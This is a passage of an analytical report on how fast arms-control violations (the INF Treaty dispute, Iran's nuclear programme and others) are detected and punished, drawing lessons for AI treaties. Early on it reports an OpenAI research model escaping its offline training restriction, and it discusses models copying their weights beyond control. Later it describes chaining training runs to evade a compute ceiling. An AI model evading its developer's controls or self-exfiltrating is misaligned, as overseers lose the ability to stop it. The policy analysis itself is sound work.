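| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 16 |

The leader is six months ahead throughout. Below the threshold, the advantage from that lead shrinks over time, so a response that freezes the violator's chip supply gives the others a chance to catch up. Above it, the advantage becomes huge, and a freeze that leaves the violator with its existing chips doesn't stop the growth. The growth in the last row can't continue for long, since the formula gives the leader infinite efficiency two months later. In reality, a shortage of compute, data or human judgement would slow it first, but perhaps not before the lead had become decisive.

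If the estimate of 9% is about right, a violator's lead does not yet compound in this way, and a late response can still partly reduce it. The parties to a treaty that relied on this would need to keep checking the estimate.

### A model outside its developer's control

A milder form of loss of control has already happened, and developers have reversed it. On 20 September an OpenAI research model meant to train offline got around that restriction and reached a public chatbot. The company stopped the run within about three hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It could do so because the model was still running on OpenAI's own computers.

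That remedy would fail if a model copied its weights to machines elsewhere. In a passage of its safety documentation quoted by thezvi, OpenAI warns that research agents may have opportunities to obtain credentials or model weights. Deleting an escaped copy would pose the same problem as deleting a stolen one, except that there might be no thief to question and no informant to come forward. The copy would still need chips, so data centre owners could shut it down wherever they found it. But a treaty's compliance procedure would be of little use, since the accused government might be as unable to stop the model as everyone else.

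## Case history: the INF Treaty dispute

The INF Treaty dispute provides dates for every stage from a secret activity to a response. It concerned one Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8. Nearly all the public information about how Russia developed the missile comes from the US government, and Russia denies that it broke the treaty, so the early dates are American claims.

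### What the treaty banned

The treaty banned the possession, production and flight-testing of ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. By the deadline in June 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. The ban did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. A party could test those missiles on land if it fired them from a fixed launcher used only for testing.

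Whether a test was lawful could therefore depend on where the party meant to base the missile. Range was also hard to determine, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before it ran out of fuel, and a cruise missile can turn in flight or come down early. The Congressional Research Service explains that one observed flight is unlikely to give analysts enough data, and they may also have to estimate the missile's weight and fuel capacity.

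The treaty created a Special Verification Commission to address questions about compliance. Either side could call a meeting, and the other had to attend. But the commission consisted of the parties themselves, so it could not settle a dispute unless the accused party agreed.

### From the first tests to the American exit

Russia had wanted to leave the treaty for some time. In her Senate testimony, *The Future of Arms Control Post-Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, Thompson (2019), the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said that senior Russian officials first suggested in 2004 that both countries withdraw together. The United States did not respond as Russia had hoped. By the American account, Russia then began secretly developing the 9M729, probably in the mid-2000s, and first flew it in 2008.

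The Obama administration began to tell members of Congress about its concerns in late 2011. It raised them with Moscow in May 2013 and briefed its NATO allies in January 2014. In late July 2014, the State Department published its finding that Russia was violating the treaty, and Obama wrote to Vladimir Putin to propose talks.

Sources disagree about when the United States first complained to Russia. NATO's factsheet *The INF Treaty* (2019) gives July 2014, which is the date of the public charge. Topychkanov, Kile and Davis give 2013 in *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament*, written for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. American documents show that 2013 is right. In its July 2014 report, the State Department said that the United States had raised the matter several times during 2013, and Thompson testified that the private complaints began that year. According to RFE/RL,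 Brian McKeon, a Pentagon official, told Congress that they began in May.

Technical experts from the two countries then met in September 2014, April 2015, November 2016, December 2017 and June 2018, according to the State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). The November 2016 and December 2017 meetings were sessions of the Special Verification Commission, which had last met in 2000 according to the Congressional Research Service, or in 2003 according to Topychkanov and colleagues. The United States waited more than two years after publicly accusing Russia before calling a session, and neither session made progress. The gaps between expert meetings ranged from about six months to 19 months, so a developer could have finished a 90-day training run in any of them.

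Meanwhile, Russia moved from testing to deployment. In October 2016 the press reported that Russia was producing more missiles than a test programme needed. It evidently deployed the missile that December. The New York Times reported the deployment in February 2017, and General Paul Selva, the second most senior US military officer, confirmed it to Congress on 8 March.

On 8 December 2017, the Trump administration announced a strategy that combined further diplomacy, sanctions on companies involved in making the missile, and research into an American missile of the banned range. The treaty allowed such research but not building or testing the missile. Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. On 4 December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in "material breach", a legal term for a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend its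 own obligations, and gave it 60 days to comply. The United States suspended its obligations and gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and it left the treaty on 2 August.

| Stage | Event | Date | Time since previous event | Time until US withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity begins | Secret development | Mid-2000s | – | About 14 years |
| Activity begins | First flight tests | 2008 | About 3 years | About 11 years |
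| Detection | Administration briefs members of Congress | Late 2011 | About 3 years | Nearly 8 years |
| Accusation | Private complaint to Moscow | May 2013 | About 18 months | Just over 6 years |
| Formal finding | Public charge | July 2014 | 14 months | 5 years |
| Response | Sanctions and missile research | December 2017 | 3 years 4 months | 20 months |
| Response | Ultimatum | December 2018 | 12 months | 8 months |
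| Response | Withdrawal | August 2019 | 8 months | – |

The dispute lasted five, six, eight, 11 or 14 years, depending on the starting point. For the timing condition, the count should start when the violation began. The treaty banned production and flight tests but not design work, so 2008 (11 years) is a better starting point than the mid-2000s (14 years).

The detection lag, counted from 2008, was at most about three years, while the response time was at least eight. The 2017 sanctions neither stopped nor offset the violation. Withdrawal allowed the United States to build matching missiles, but it did not test one until 18 August 2019 (Topychkanov and Davis, *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*), and that test did not offset Russia's deployed battalions.

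### Two lawful-looking tests

The detection lag was long partly because of how Russia tested the missile. Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described the method to reporters in November 2018 (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). He said Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which would have been lawful for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which would have been lawful for a short-range missile. Together, the tests let Russia develop a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Russia was also developing permitted cruise missiles at the same site, and Coats thought it had probably expected them to hide the violation.

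American analysts therefore had to establish that both kinds of flight involved the same missile. Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state for arms control under Obama, told Congress in 2015 that the United States knew in 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile. It learned only later in the test series that the missile was ground-launched.

Some members of Congress suspected a political reason for the delay. In February 2014, two senators asked whether the administration had delayed telling Congress to keep the issue from interfering with the Senate's earlier debate on ratifying New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service thinks a confident finding probably required data from more than a few launches. The administration could have needed more data and also had a political reason to wait.

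An AI developer could exploit a compute ceiling in a similar way. It could declare several training runs, each below the ceiling, and secretly start each one from the weights the last one produced. Every run would look lawful, and inspectors would have to prove that the runs together trained a single model.

American inspectors could not visit the test site. Their right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, about seven years before the missile's first flight. Continued inspections would have covered only designated sites and might have missed the missile. Inspectors who found it could not have determined its range by looking at it. Thompson said in January 2019 that an inspection would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel". Inspections might still have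 proved that the missile existed, which Russia denied for more than four years.

### Secrecy and the search for allies

The 2014 finding named neither the missile nor the date of the violation, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* pointed out at the time. Privately, the United States gave Russia much more detail, including the test coordinates, the names of the companies involved and Russia's designation for the launcher's chassis. Russia still claimed not to know which missile the Americans meant. It did not admit that the missile existed until Washington published the name 9M729 in late 2017.

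Publication achieved in weeks what years of sharing evidence privately had not, which suggests that earlier disclosure would have saved time, though perhaps not much, because Russia immediately began to argue that the missile could not fly 500 kilometres. The United States also had reasons for caution. Coats believed that Russia asked for more information to learn how the Americans had detected the violation. The Diplomat (2018) suggests that the Obama administration published no "smoking gun" partly because the violation was less straightforward than a single long flight from a mobile launcher.

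The NATO allies took almost five years from their first briefing to endorse the American finding. At their 2016 summit, they only called on Russia to preserve the treaty through full compliance. In July 2018 they declared that "the most plausible assessment" was that Russia was violating it. The Dutch government said in late November that it had independently confirmed the violation, and on 4 December NATO's foreign ministers agreed that Russia was in material breach. At the same meeting, allies led by Germany pressed Pompeo to try diplomacy one last time, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018).

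It is unclear how much of the delay the allies caused. The United States did not need their consent to impose sanctions or leave the treaty. Only the 60-day grace period was clearly due to them. Thompson said that consulting the allies won their unanimous support for the withdrawal.

### The case for waiting

The longest interval in the table, from the public charge to the first penalties, was due more to policy than to evidence. In late 2014 Gottemoeller told a House hearing that the government was preparing military and economic responses, according to Roll Call's *State Enforces Cold War Nuclear Arms Pact* (2015). A new administration announced the first of them three years later. Obama's officials thought the treaty still served American interests and wanted Russia to return to compliance.

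They also believed that exposure was working. Gottemoeller argued in December 2015 that Russia could not pursue the programme freely, because deploying the missile would confirm to the world that it had broken the treaty. A year later Russia deployed it anyway. Russia might have done so sooner without the publicity, but we can't tell from the public record.

The risk also seemed tolerable. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, wrote in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", though he thought it could undermine other arms control agreements. A government that believes this has time for another round of talks. If it believed that a forbidden AI model might give a rival a decisive lead, it would have more reason to hurry, but also more reason to fear acting on a mistake.

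Russia had less reason to hurry. Coats believed it wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while it quietly built a force of the banned missiles. Russia could have withdrawn on six months' notice, as the treaty allowed, but that would have freed the United States to build its own missiles much earlier.

### Denials and countercharges

Moscow first answered that it had investigated the American complaint and considered the case closed. After it acknowledged the 9M729, it described the missile as an upgrade for its short-range Iskander-M system. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that a test at maximum range in September 2017 had covered less than 480 kilometres.

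In January 2019, Russia showed foreign military attachés a container for the 9M729 missile. It said the missile was slightly longer than an earlier model because it held a larger warhead and guidance system. The United States and most of its allies stayed away. Topychkanov and Davis note that the container may not have held a 9M729.

Russia in turn accused the United States of three violations. The first concerned target missiles used to test American missile defences. Some flew about 1,000 kilometres, and Russia argued that they had the characteristics of banned missiles. The United States answered that the treaty allowed old rocket stages for research. It also said that the ban covered only missiles tested or deployed to deliver weapons, and that the targets had never been tested or deployed for that purpose.

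Russia next argued that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile because they are unmanned and self-propelled and fly using aerodynamic lift. American officials replied that a drone releases its weapon and returns to base, so it resembles an aircraft more than a missile.

Russia's complaint about the Mk-41 launcher was harder to dismiss. US Navy ships use the launcher to fire both missile interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the United States installed a land version at a missile defence site in Romania. Russia argued that the site could launch cruise missiles of a banned range. The United States replied that the land version lacked the software and fire control hardware to do so, and that it had never tested the launcher with a ground-launched cruise missile.

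The Congressional Research Service finds the American position consistent with the treaty's text, but adds that Russia would be hard to convince because the treaty did not require any visible difference between the two versions. It suggests that further reassurance might have been politically useful. An independent American expert cited by Topychkanov and colleagues argued that the sites would violate the treaty if the United States put cruise missiles in them.

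The United States and Russia had argued about the target missiles as early as 2001, so Russia had not invented all of its countercharges in response to the US accusation of 2014. But the countercharges added a second subject to the meetings and made the dispute look mutual. At talks in Geneva in January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to demonstrate that the 9M729 could not reach 500 kilometres if the United States would demonstrate that the Mk-41 could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missiles, their launchers and the supporting equipment. A staged demonstration could not have settled the 9M729's range, but an exchange might have answered Russia's complaint about the Mk-41, which some outsiders took seriously.

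### From a test missile to battalions

The 9M729 was still being tested when the United States first complained in 2013 and when it publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia finished the flight tests in 2015 and deployed the missile in December 2016, reportedly keeping one unit at the Kapustin Yar test site and moving another to a base elsewhere in Russia. By late 2018, according to Coats, Russia had fielded several battalions, which could threaten most of Europe and parts of Asia.

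The United States therefore had a lot of warning. It was briefing Congress five years before the deployment, complained to Moscow three and a half years before, and made the charge public 29 months before. If a response had to prevent deployment, detection came early enough, but the accusers used up the remaining time, and the first sanctions came a year after the missiles were deployed.

Even after deployment, Russia could still have destroyed every 9M729 in 2019, using treaty procedures that both countries had already applied to thousands of missiles. A late response to a missile violation can succeed if the violator gives in, but that might no longer be enough if the violation involves an AI model whose weights the violator has already copied or published.

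### The treaty ended and the missile remained

The US withdrawal clearly failed as an attempt to remove the 9M729. Russia kept its missiles and was no longer bound by the treaty. One critic quoted by the Arms Control Association accused the Trump administration of having "played into Putin's hands" by tearing down the treaty without serious diplomacy to save it.

Defenders of the withdrawal had other aims. Thompson argued that a treaty binding only one side did not make the United States safer, and that tolerating the violation would have shown that cheating goes unpunished. Withdrawal addressed her first point by ending the one-sided restraint. It was weaker as a punishment, because in 2004 Russia had itself proposed leaving the treaty.

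After the United States left the treaty, Russia promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region where the United States did not. NATO rejected the offer as not credible because, in its view, Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In August 2025, Russia's Foreign Ministry said it no longer considered itself bound by the promise. That October, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine. If any of those missiles flew more than 500 kilometres, Russia had understated the missile's range, but the proof would have come six years after the treaty ended.

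A single dispute can't establish how long enforcement usually takes, and this one is a poor guide to an AI dispute. Trump also cited China's missiles, which the treaty did not limit, as a reason to leave, so the five years between the public accusation and the US withdrawal reflect more than the time the United States took to respond to Russia. Russia also developed the missile slowly, so officials could wait for another test or meeting with little apparent harm. They might have acted faster if the violation had taken only three months.

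Part of the delay did not depend on how fast the missile was developed. After the United States declared a material breach, the 60-day grace period and the treaty's six-month notice period took eight months in total. In that time, an AI developer could complete two 90-day training runs and be well into a third.

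## Case history: the Iranian nuclear file

In the INF dispute, nobody had the authority to rule on the American charge. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a stronger procedure. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the agency can report a violator to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The first sanctions on Iran came four years and four months after the public revelation of two secret nuclear sites in August 2002, although Iran had stopped enriching uranium for half of that time.

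### The route to the Security Council

Under the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who sends the report to the Board of Governors, on which 35 governments have one vote each. If the Board finds a violation, it calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith" and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board decides most questions by simple majority, and no member has a veto. In the Security Council, sanctions need nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can block them.

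Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, points out in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that the Statute sets no deadline for the Board's report, and describes how much freedom the Board has over whether to make a finding at all. South Korea and Egypt had both failed to declare nuclear material and experiments, but the Board only endorsed a summary by its chairman in each case and reported neither country. Goldschmidt thinks both were clear cases of non-compliance and that politics influenced the decisions. Libya admitted to a secret weapons programme in December 2003, and by March the Board had made a finding and reported it in a single resolution that praised Libya for cooperating. Formal findings are rare. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre, counted six in the agency's history.

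### From the revelation to the first sanctions

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges called cascades. Most power reactors need less than 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. Iran was building two enrichment plants at Natanz, a pilot plant and a much larger commercial one. At Arak it was building a plant to make heavy water, for a type of reactor well suited to producing plutonium.

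| Date | Step in the dispute | Time since previous step | Enrichment programme at that date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 August 2002 | Exile group reveals Natanz and Arak | – | Natanz under construction |
| 21 February 2003 | IAEA chief visits Natanz | 6 months | Over 100 centrifuge casings in place |
| 12 September 2003 | Board sets a deadline | Nearly 7 months | Tests with uranium under way; 1.2% at most, by Iran's account |
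| 21 October 2003 | Tehran declaration | Under 6 weeks | Suspension about to begin |
| 15 November 2004 | Paris Agreement | Nearly 13 months | No enrichment |
| 24 September 2005 | Board finds non-compliance | 10 months | No enrichment, but Iran is making uranium gas again |
| 4 February 2006 | Board reports Iran to the Council | Over 4 months | Enrichment work restarting |
| 31 July 2006 | Resolution 1696 demands suspension | Nearly 6 months | One cascade of 164 centrifuges; about 3.5% |
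| 23 December 2006 | Resolution 1737 imposes sanctions | Nearly 5 months | Two cascades of 164; below 5% |

The IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran about the sites in September 2002 and agreed on an October visit, but Iran did not host it until February 2003. By then Iran had installed over 100 of the about 1,000 centrifuge casings planned for the pilot plant, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). The commercial plant was designed for more than 50,000 centrifuges.

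Building these plants in secret was probably lawful at the time. Under the rule then in force for Iran, it did not have to give the IAEA the design of a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. The violations that the agency reported in June 2003 dated back to 1991, when Iran imported 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds without declaring them. Iran had also processed some of this material in secret. The import went undetected for about 12 years.

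In 1992 the IAEA asked states to declare new plants as soon as they decided to build them. Iran accepted this rule only in February 2003, after Natanz was exposed. An AI treaty that required parties to declare data centres only shortly before training began would have the same weakness as Iran's earlier rule, because a party could secretly build almost everything it needed without breaking the treaty.

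Confirming the violations took most of 2003, even with inspectors in the country. Iran claimed that it had developed its centrifuges using computer simulations and no uranium. When inspectors noticed that a cylinder of uranium gas was too light, Iran blamed leaking valves for the missing 1.9 kilograms. Iran at first refused to let inspectors take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, where it had made centrifuge parts. They took samples there in August and found particles of enriched uranium that didn't match anything Iran had declared. In late October, eight months after its first denial, Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at the workshop, according to the IAEA's November report.

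The accusing governments disagreed about how quickly to act. In September 2003 the United States and Britain circulated a resolution declaring Iran in violation, but the Board adopted a softer text that gave Iran until the end of October to disclose everything (Johnson, 2003, *IAEA Adopts Critical Resolution in Deepening Crisis over Iran's Nuclear Programme*). The United States had been isolated when it pushed to send the case to the Security Council, according to Arab News' *Iran in Breach of UN Nuclear Obligations*. Iran's ambassador accused some members of wanting an "express ticket to the Security Council" (Salehi, 2003, *Statement by Amb. Ali A. Salehi, Islamic Republic of Iran*).

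On 21 October, ten days before the deadline, the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany agreed a declaration in Tehran. Iran promised to cooperate with the IAEA, to sign an Additional Protocol giving inspectors wider access, and to suspend enrichment, which it did on 10 November. In return, the Europeans indicated that the Board should be able to settle the matter itself. Goldschmidt says this was the main reason the Board did not report Iran in November, although it had just received an account of Iran's breaches that he calls "comprehensive and damning".

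In the summer of 2004, Iran told the agency that it intended to resume making centrifuges and uranium gas. In November, Iran restored the suspension and extended it to both activities under the Paris Agreement with the same three European countries. It stopped complying in August 2005, when it restarted the plant at Isfahan that converts uranium into gas. The Board found Iran in non-compliance the following month by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. The Board did not specify when or under what circumstances it would notify the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*. The British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, described the delay as another opportunity for Iran.

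In January 2006 Iran broke the agency's seals at Natanz and resumed work on enrichment. The Board reported Iran to the Council on 4 February, but almost 11 months passed before the Council imposed sanctions. The Council first asked Iran to suspend enrichment within 30 days, then made suspension a legal obligation in Resolution 1696, with a deadline of 31 August. It imposed the sanctions in Resolution 1737, which restricted trade in nuclear and missile technology and froze the assets of named companies and officials.

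### Did the diplomacy waste time or buy it?

Fifty-two months passed between the revelation and the first sanctions. For the first 15, Iran was free to build and test. For the next 26, from November 2003 to January 2006, it enriched no uranium, although it was free to do related work for part of that time. For the last 11, it enriched uranium while the Board and the Council debated.

Critics of the diplomacy can argue that the Board waited 22 months to draw a conclusion the evidence had supported from the start, since its finding of September 2005 relied on breaches that the Director General had already described in November 2003. Iran also made good use of this time. Hassan Rouhani, who led its negotiating team, told Iranian officials that while the country was talking to the Europeans, it had completed work at Isfahan, the main source of uranium gas for the centrifuges at Natanz.

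Iran's own plans are evidence that the suspensions slowed its enrichment program. In February 2003 it told the IAEA that the pilot plant would have all its 1,000 or so centrifuges by the end of that year, and that it expected to start installing centrifuges in the commercial plant in early 2005. At the end of 2006, the pilot plant had two cascades totaling 328 centrifuges. Installation in the commercial plant began in early 2007, two years late. The suspensions probably do not account for the whole delay, since the plans may have been optimistic and centrifuges are hard to run. But Iran moved quickly after it broke the seals in January 2006, and in April it announced that it had enriched uranium to 3.5%.

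An earlier referral might not have stopped the programme either. The Board's majority did not want one in 2003, and Russia and China could have vetoed sanctions. Iran kept enriching after sanctions came, and by November 2007 it had installed nearly 3,000 centrifuges in the commercial plant. Under earlier sanctions, Iran might have been more willing to give up what was then a smaller programme, but nobody can test that.

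The diplomacy is partly defensible because the suspensions held back enrichment for about two years, but the governments did not reach a lasting settlement in that time. The complaint about wasted time is strongest for 2006, when nothing held Iran back and the Council still needed almost 11 months.

A suspension can therefore make a slow procedure tolerable, because the violator's progress stops while the accusers investigate. An AI agreement could require an accused party to pause a suspicious training run until inspectors had finished. At Natanz the IAEA could put seals on idle centrifuges and check them later. Inspectors would find it harder to confirm that a paused training run had not continued elsewhere from a copied checkpoint. The accused party could also use the pause to build more data centres or improve its training methods, much as Iran used its suspension to make progress at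 Isfahan.

### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

The Security Council added sanctions until 2010, then suspended them under a deal that Iran reached with six powers in 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep only a small stock. Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019, and in 2021 it started enriching to 60%.

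Meanwhile, the IAEA was investigating uranium traces at sites that Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate fully with this investigation since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. The Board put off deciding when to report the finding to the Security Council (UK government, 2025), as it had in 2005.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the day after the Board's vote. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the strikes ended on 24 June, according to the IAEA's November 2026 report, published in Persian in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The vote is very unlikely to have caused the attack, because an operation on that scale takes much longer than a day to prepare. At most, the vote may have affected the timing or helped Israel justify the attack.

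Military action was the quickest response to any finding in the Iranian case, but it cut the inspections short. On the day of the Board's vote, Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June. The strikes prevented the visit, and in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The agency withdrew all its inspectors from the country at the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

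The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on the day the strikes began, and has since been unable to verify the material's location or condition. The strikes damaged plants that might have enriched it further, but they left the other parties knowing less about Iran's existing uranium. An attack on a data centre could have a similar result if a copy of the model's weights was already stored elsewhere.

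### Thirty days to restore sanctions

Two months after the strikes, Britain, France and Germany invoked the snapback procedure in Resolution 2231, with which the Security Council had endorsed the 2015 deal. The procedure was included in case Russia or China tried to protect Iran from new sanctions. It had the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, rather than on whether to reimpose sanctions, so a veto would bring the sanctions back.

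A party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to perform its commitments. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue their suspension. Russia could veto a normal sanctions resolution, but vetoing this one would bring the sanctions back. Britain or France could use the same veto to end the relief. A deadlocked Council would therefore favour the accusers, without the great powers having to give up their vetoes, as Baruch had asked them to do in 1946.

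The three European governments gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted for a resolution to continue the relief, which needed nine votes to pass, even without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed on 26 September. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York, 30 days after the notice. That November, the three governments and the United States referred to six restored resolutions in a joint statement to the IAEA Board, published by the UK government (2025). The resolutions again ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment.

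In 2006 the Council took 322 days to go from the Board's report to its first sanctions, so the snapback was more than ten times as fast. But the snapback restored measures that the Council had already negotiated between 2006 and 2010. An AI treaty could copy the reversed vote, but its drafters would have to agree on the penalties in advance.

Russia and China argued that the snapback was void because the Europeans had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure and could not invoke an agreement they had failed to honour. The Europeans answered that they had started the procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches justified their own departures from the deal. When Resolution 2231 reached its expiry date on 18 October 2025, Russia, China and Iran declared that the Council no longer had any reason to deal with the nuclear file.

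States had argued before about who may start a snapback. The first Trump administration tried to trigger one in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Nearly all the other Council members said the United States had given up that right, and the Council treated the attempt as having no effect. An automatic procedure avoids a vote on punishment, but states can still dispute whether anyone has validly started it.

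That argument has weakened the restored sanctions. In June 2026 a group of Arab and Western governments was still urging all UN members to apply them (Arab News, *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*, 2026). The UN committee that should oversee them was paralysed in September, according to the headline of Kossaify (2026), *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The Council's legal response took 30 days, but governments must also carry out that response if it is to stop or offset a violation.

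The snapback came more than six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits, though the Europeans could have triggered it at any point in between. They held back partly because the United States had broken its own commitments first, and they hoped that all sides would return to the deal. They also had only one penalty to threaten, and using it would end the agreement they were trying to save. Iran had warned that it might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The expiry date in October 2025 finally forced a decision, because after it the Europeans would have lost the power to act.

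The reversed vote shortened the Council's decision time, but not the years in which the accusers hesitated to ask for a decision. Smaller penalties might have helped, since a government is more likely to use a measure early if it doesn't destroy the whole agreement.

### The position in late 2026

Inspections resumed only briefly and in part. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspectors could return, and inspectors visited many of the undamaged sites. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board adopted another resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium. A new war began on 28 February 2026, with further attacks on nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

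On 9 September 2026 the Board finally voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Gauquelin and Zappei (2026), in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, note that it was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years. It came 15 months after the finding of non-compliance, compared with just over four months in 2005 and 2006. (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026. According to The Express Tribune (2026), the referral cites the finding of 12 June 2025, and the June 2026 resolution told Iran to declare its remaining uranium and let inspectors verify it.)

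Russia, China and Niger voted against the referral. The Arms Control Association thinks Security Council action is unlikely because Russia and China can veto it and, like Iran, say the referral has no legal basis. The Council met on the issue in October, and Russia disputed the meeting's legality, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. The Council has already used the reversed vote, so that is no longer available either.

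Iran's ambassador to the IAEA told the Board that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian said later in September that Iran would accept verification, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor that month but had no access to other facilities. In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, which is not the same as having evidence of diversion. It urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return.

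The prospects for a wider agreement were poor in early December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said on 1 December that he still thought a deal was achievable, and described a possible exchange of limited uranium enrichment by Iran for renewed free shipping through the Strait of Hormuz (Khaleej Times' *UN chief calls US February attack on Iran 'miscalculation', says deal possible* (2026)). Trump, whose navy was blockading Iran's ports, said the United States no longer needed an agreement, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

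## Case histories: other disputes, slow and fast

The INF dispute lasted five years from the public charge to the American withdrawal, and the Iranian one four years and four months from the revelation to the first sanctions. Neither seems unusually slow compared with six other disputes. In four of the six, about two years or more passed between credible evidence and the response. The other two, both in Syria, seem to have moved faster, and both involved air strikes or the threat of them.

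The response in the table is the first measure that stopped or offset the violation. North Korea's second dispute had no such measure, so the table lists the UN sanctions that followed its nuclear test.

| Case | Activity begins | Detection | Accusation | Formal finding | Response | Detection lag | Response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1979–1981 | July 1983 | By January 1984 | January 1984 | Construction halt, October 1987 | 2–4 years | 4 years 3 months |
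| Soviet biological weapons | Mid-1970s | Early 1980 | By March 1980 | January 1984 | Russian decree, April 1992 | About 5 years | 12 years |
| North Korea's plutonium | False declaration, May 1992 | Later in 1992 | February 1993 | April 1993 | Freeze, October 1994 | Months | About 2 years |
| North Korea's enrichment and withdrawal | Unknown | By October 2002 | October 2002 | February 2003 | Sanctions, October 2006 | Unknown | 4 years, without success |
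| Syria's Al Kibar reactor | Unknown | By September 2007 | 2008 | June 2011 | Air strike, September 2007 | Unknown | Unknown, but before any accusation |
| Syria's chemical weapons | Attack, 21 August 2013 | Same day | Within days | 16 September 2013 | Resolution 2118, 27 September 2013 | Less than a day | 37 days |

The response clearly took longer than detection in North Korea's first dispute and in the chemical weapons case. It probably did for the radar too, though the two intervals were about equal if construction began in 1979. For the biological weapons, whether it did depends on which evidence counts as credible.

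### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted Soviet and American defences against missiles. It allowed large early-warning radars only along a country's borders and facing outward, because one deep inland could help defend the whole country. American officials valued the rule as a source of warning, because a country preparing a forbidden defence would have to start with a huge radar building that would take years to construct and that satellites could see.

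The Soviet Union had been building a phased-array radar in Siberia, about 760 kilometres from the nearest border, for years before US analysts identified it in July 1983. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) compares it with similar radars and estimates that construction had begun two to two and a half years before the discovery. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) puts the start a decade before the article, or around 1979, which would mean the radar went undetected for about four years.

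The formal finding took only six months. President Reagan (1984) told Congress in January that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty, after talks in the treaty's consultative commission failed. The Soviet Union claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a purpose for which the treaty allowed radars anywhere.

The United States then spent years deciding how to respond. In July 1988 Colin Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* told Reagan that his advisers disagreed over whether to declare a material breach, the step the United States took against Russia in 2018. Some thought that anything less would show the Soviets that Washington was not serious. Others pointed out that no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty, and that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak.

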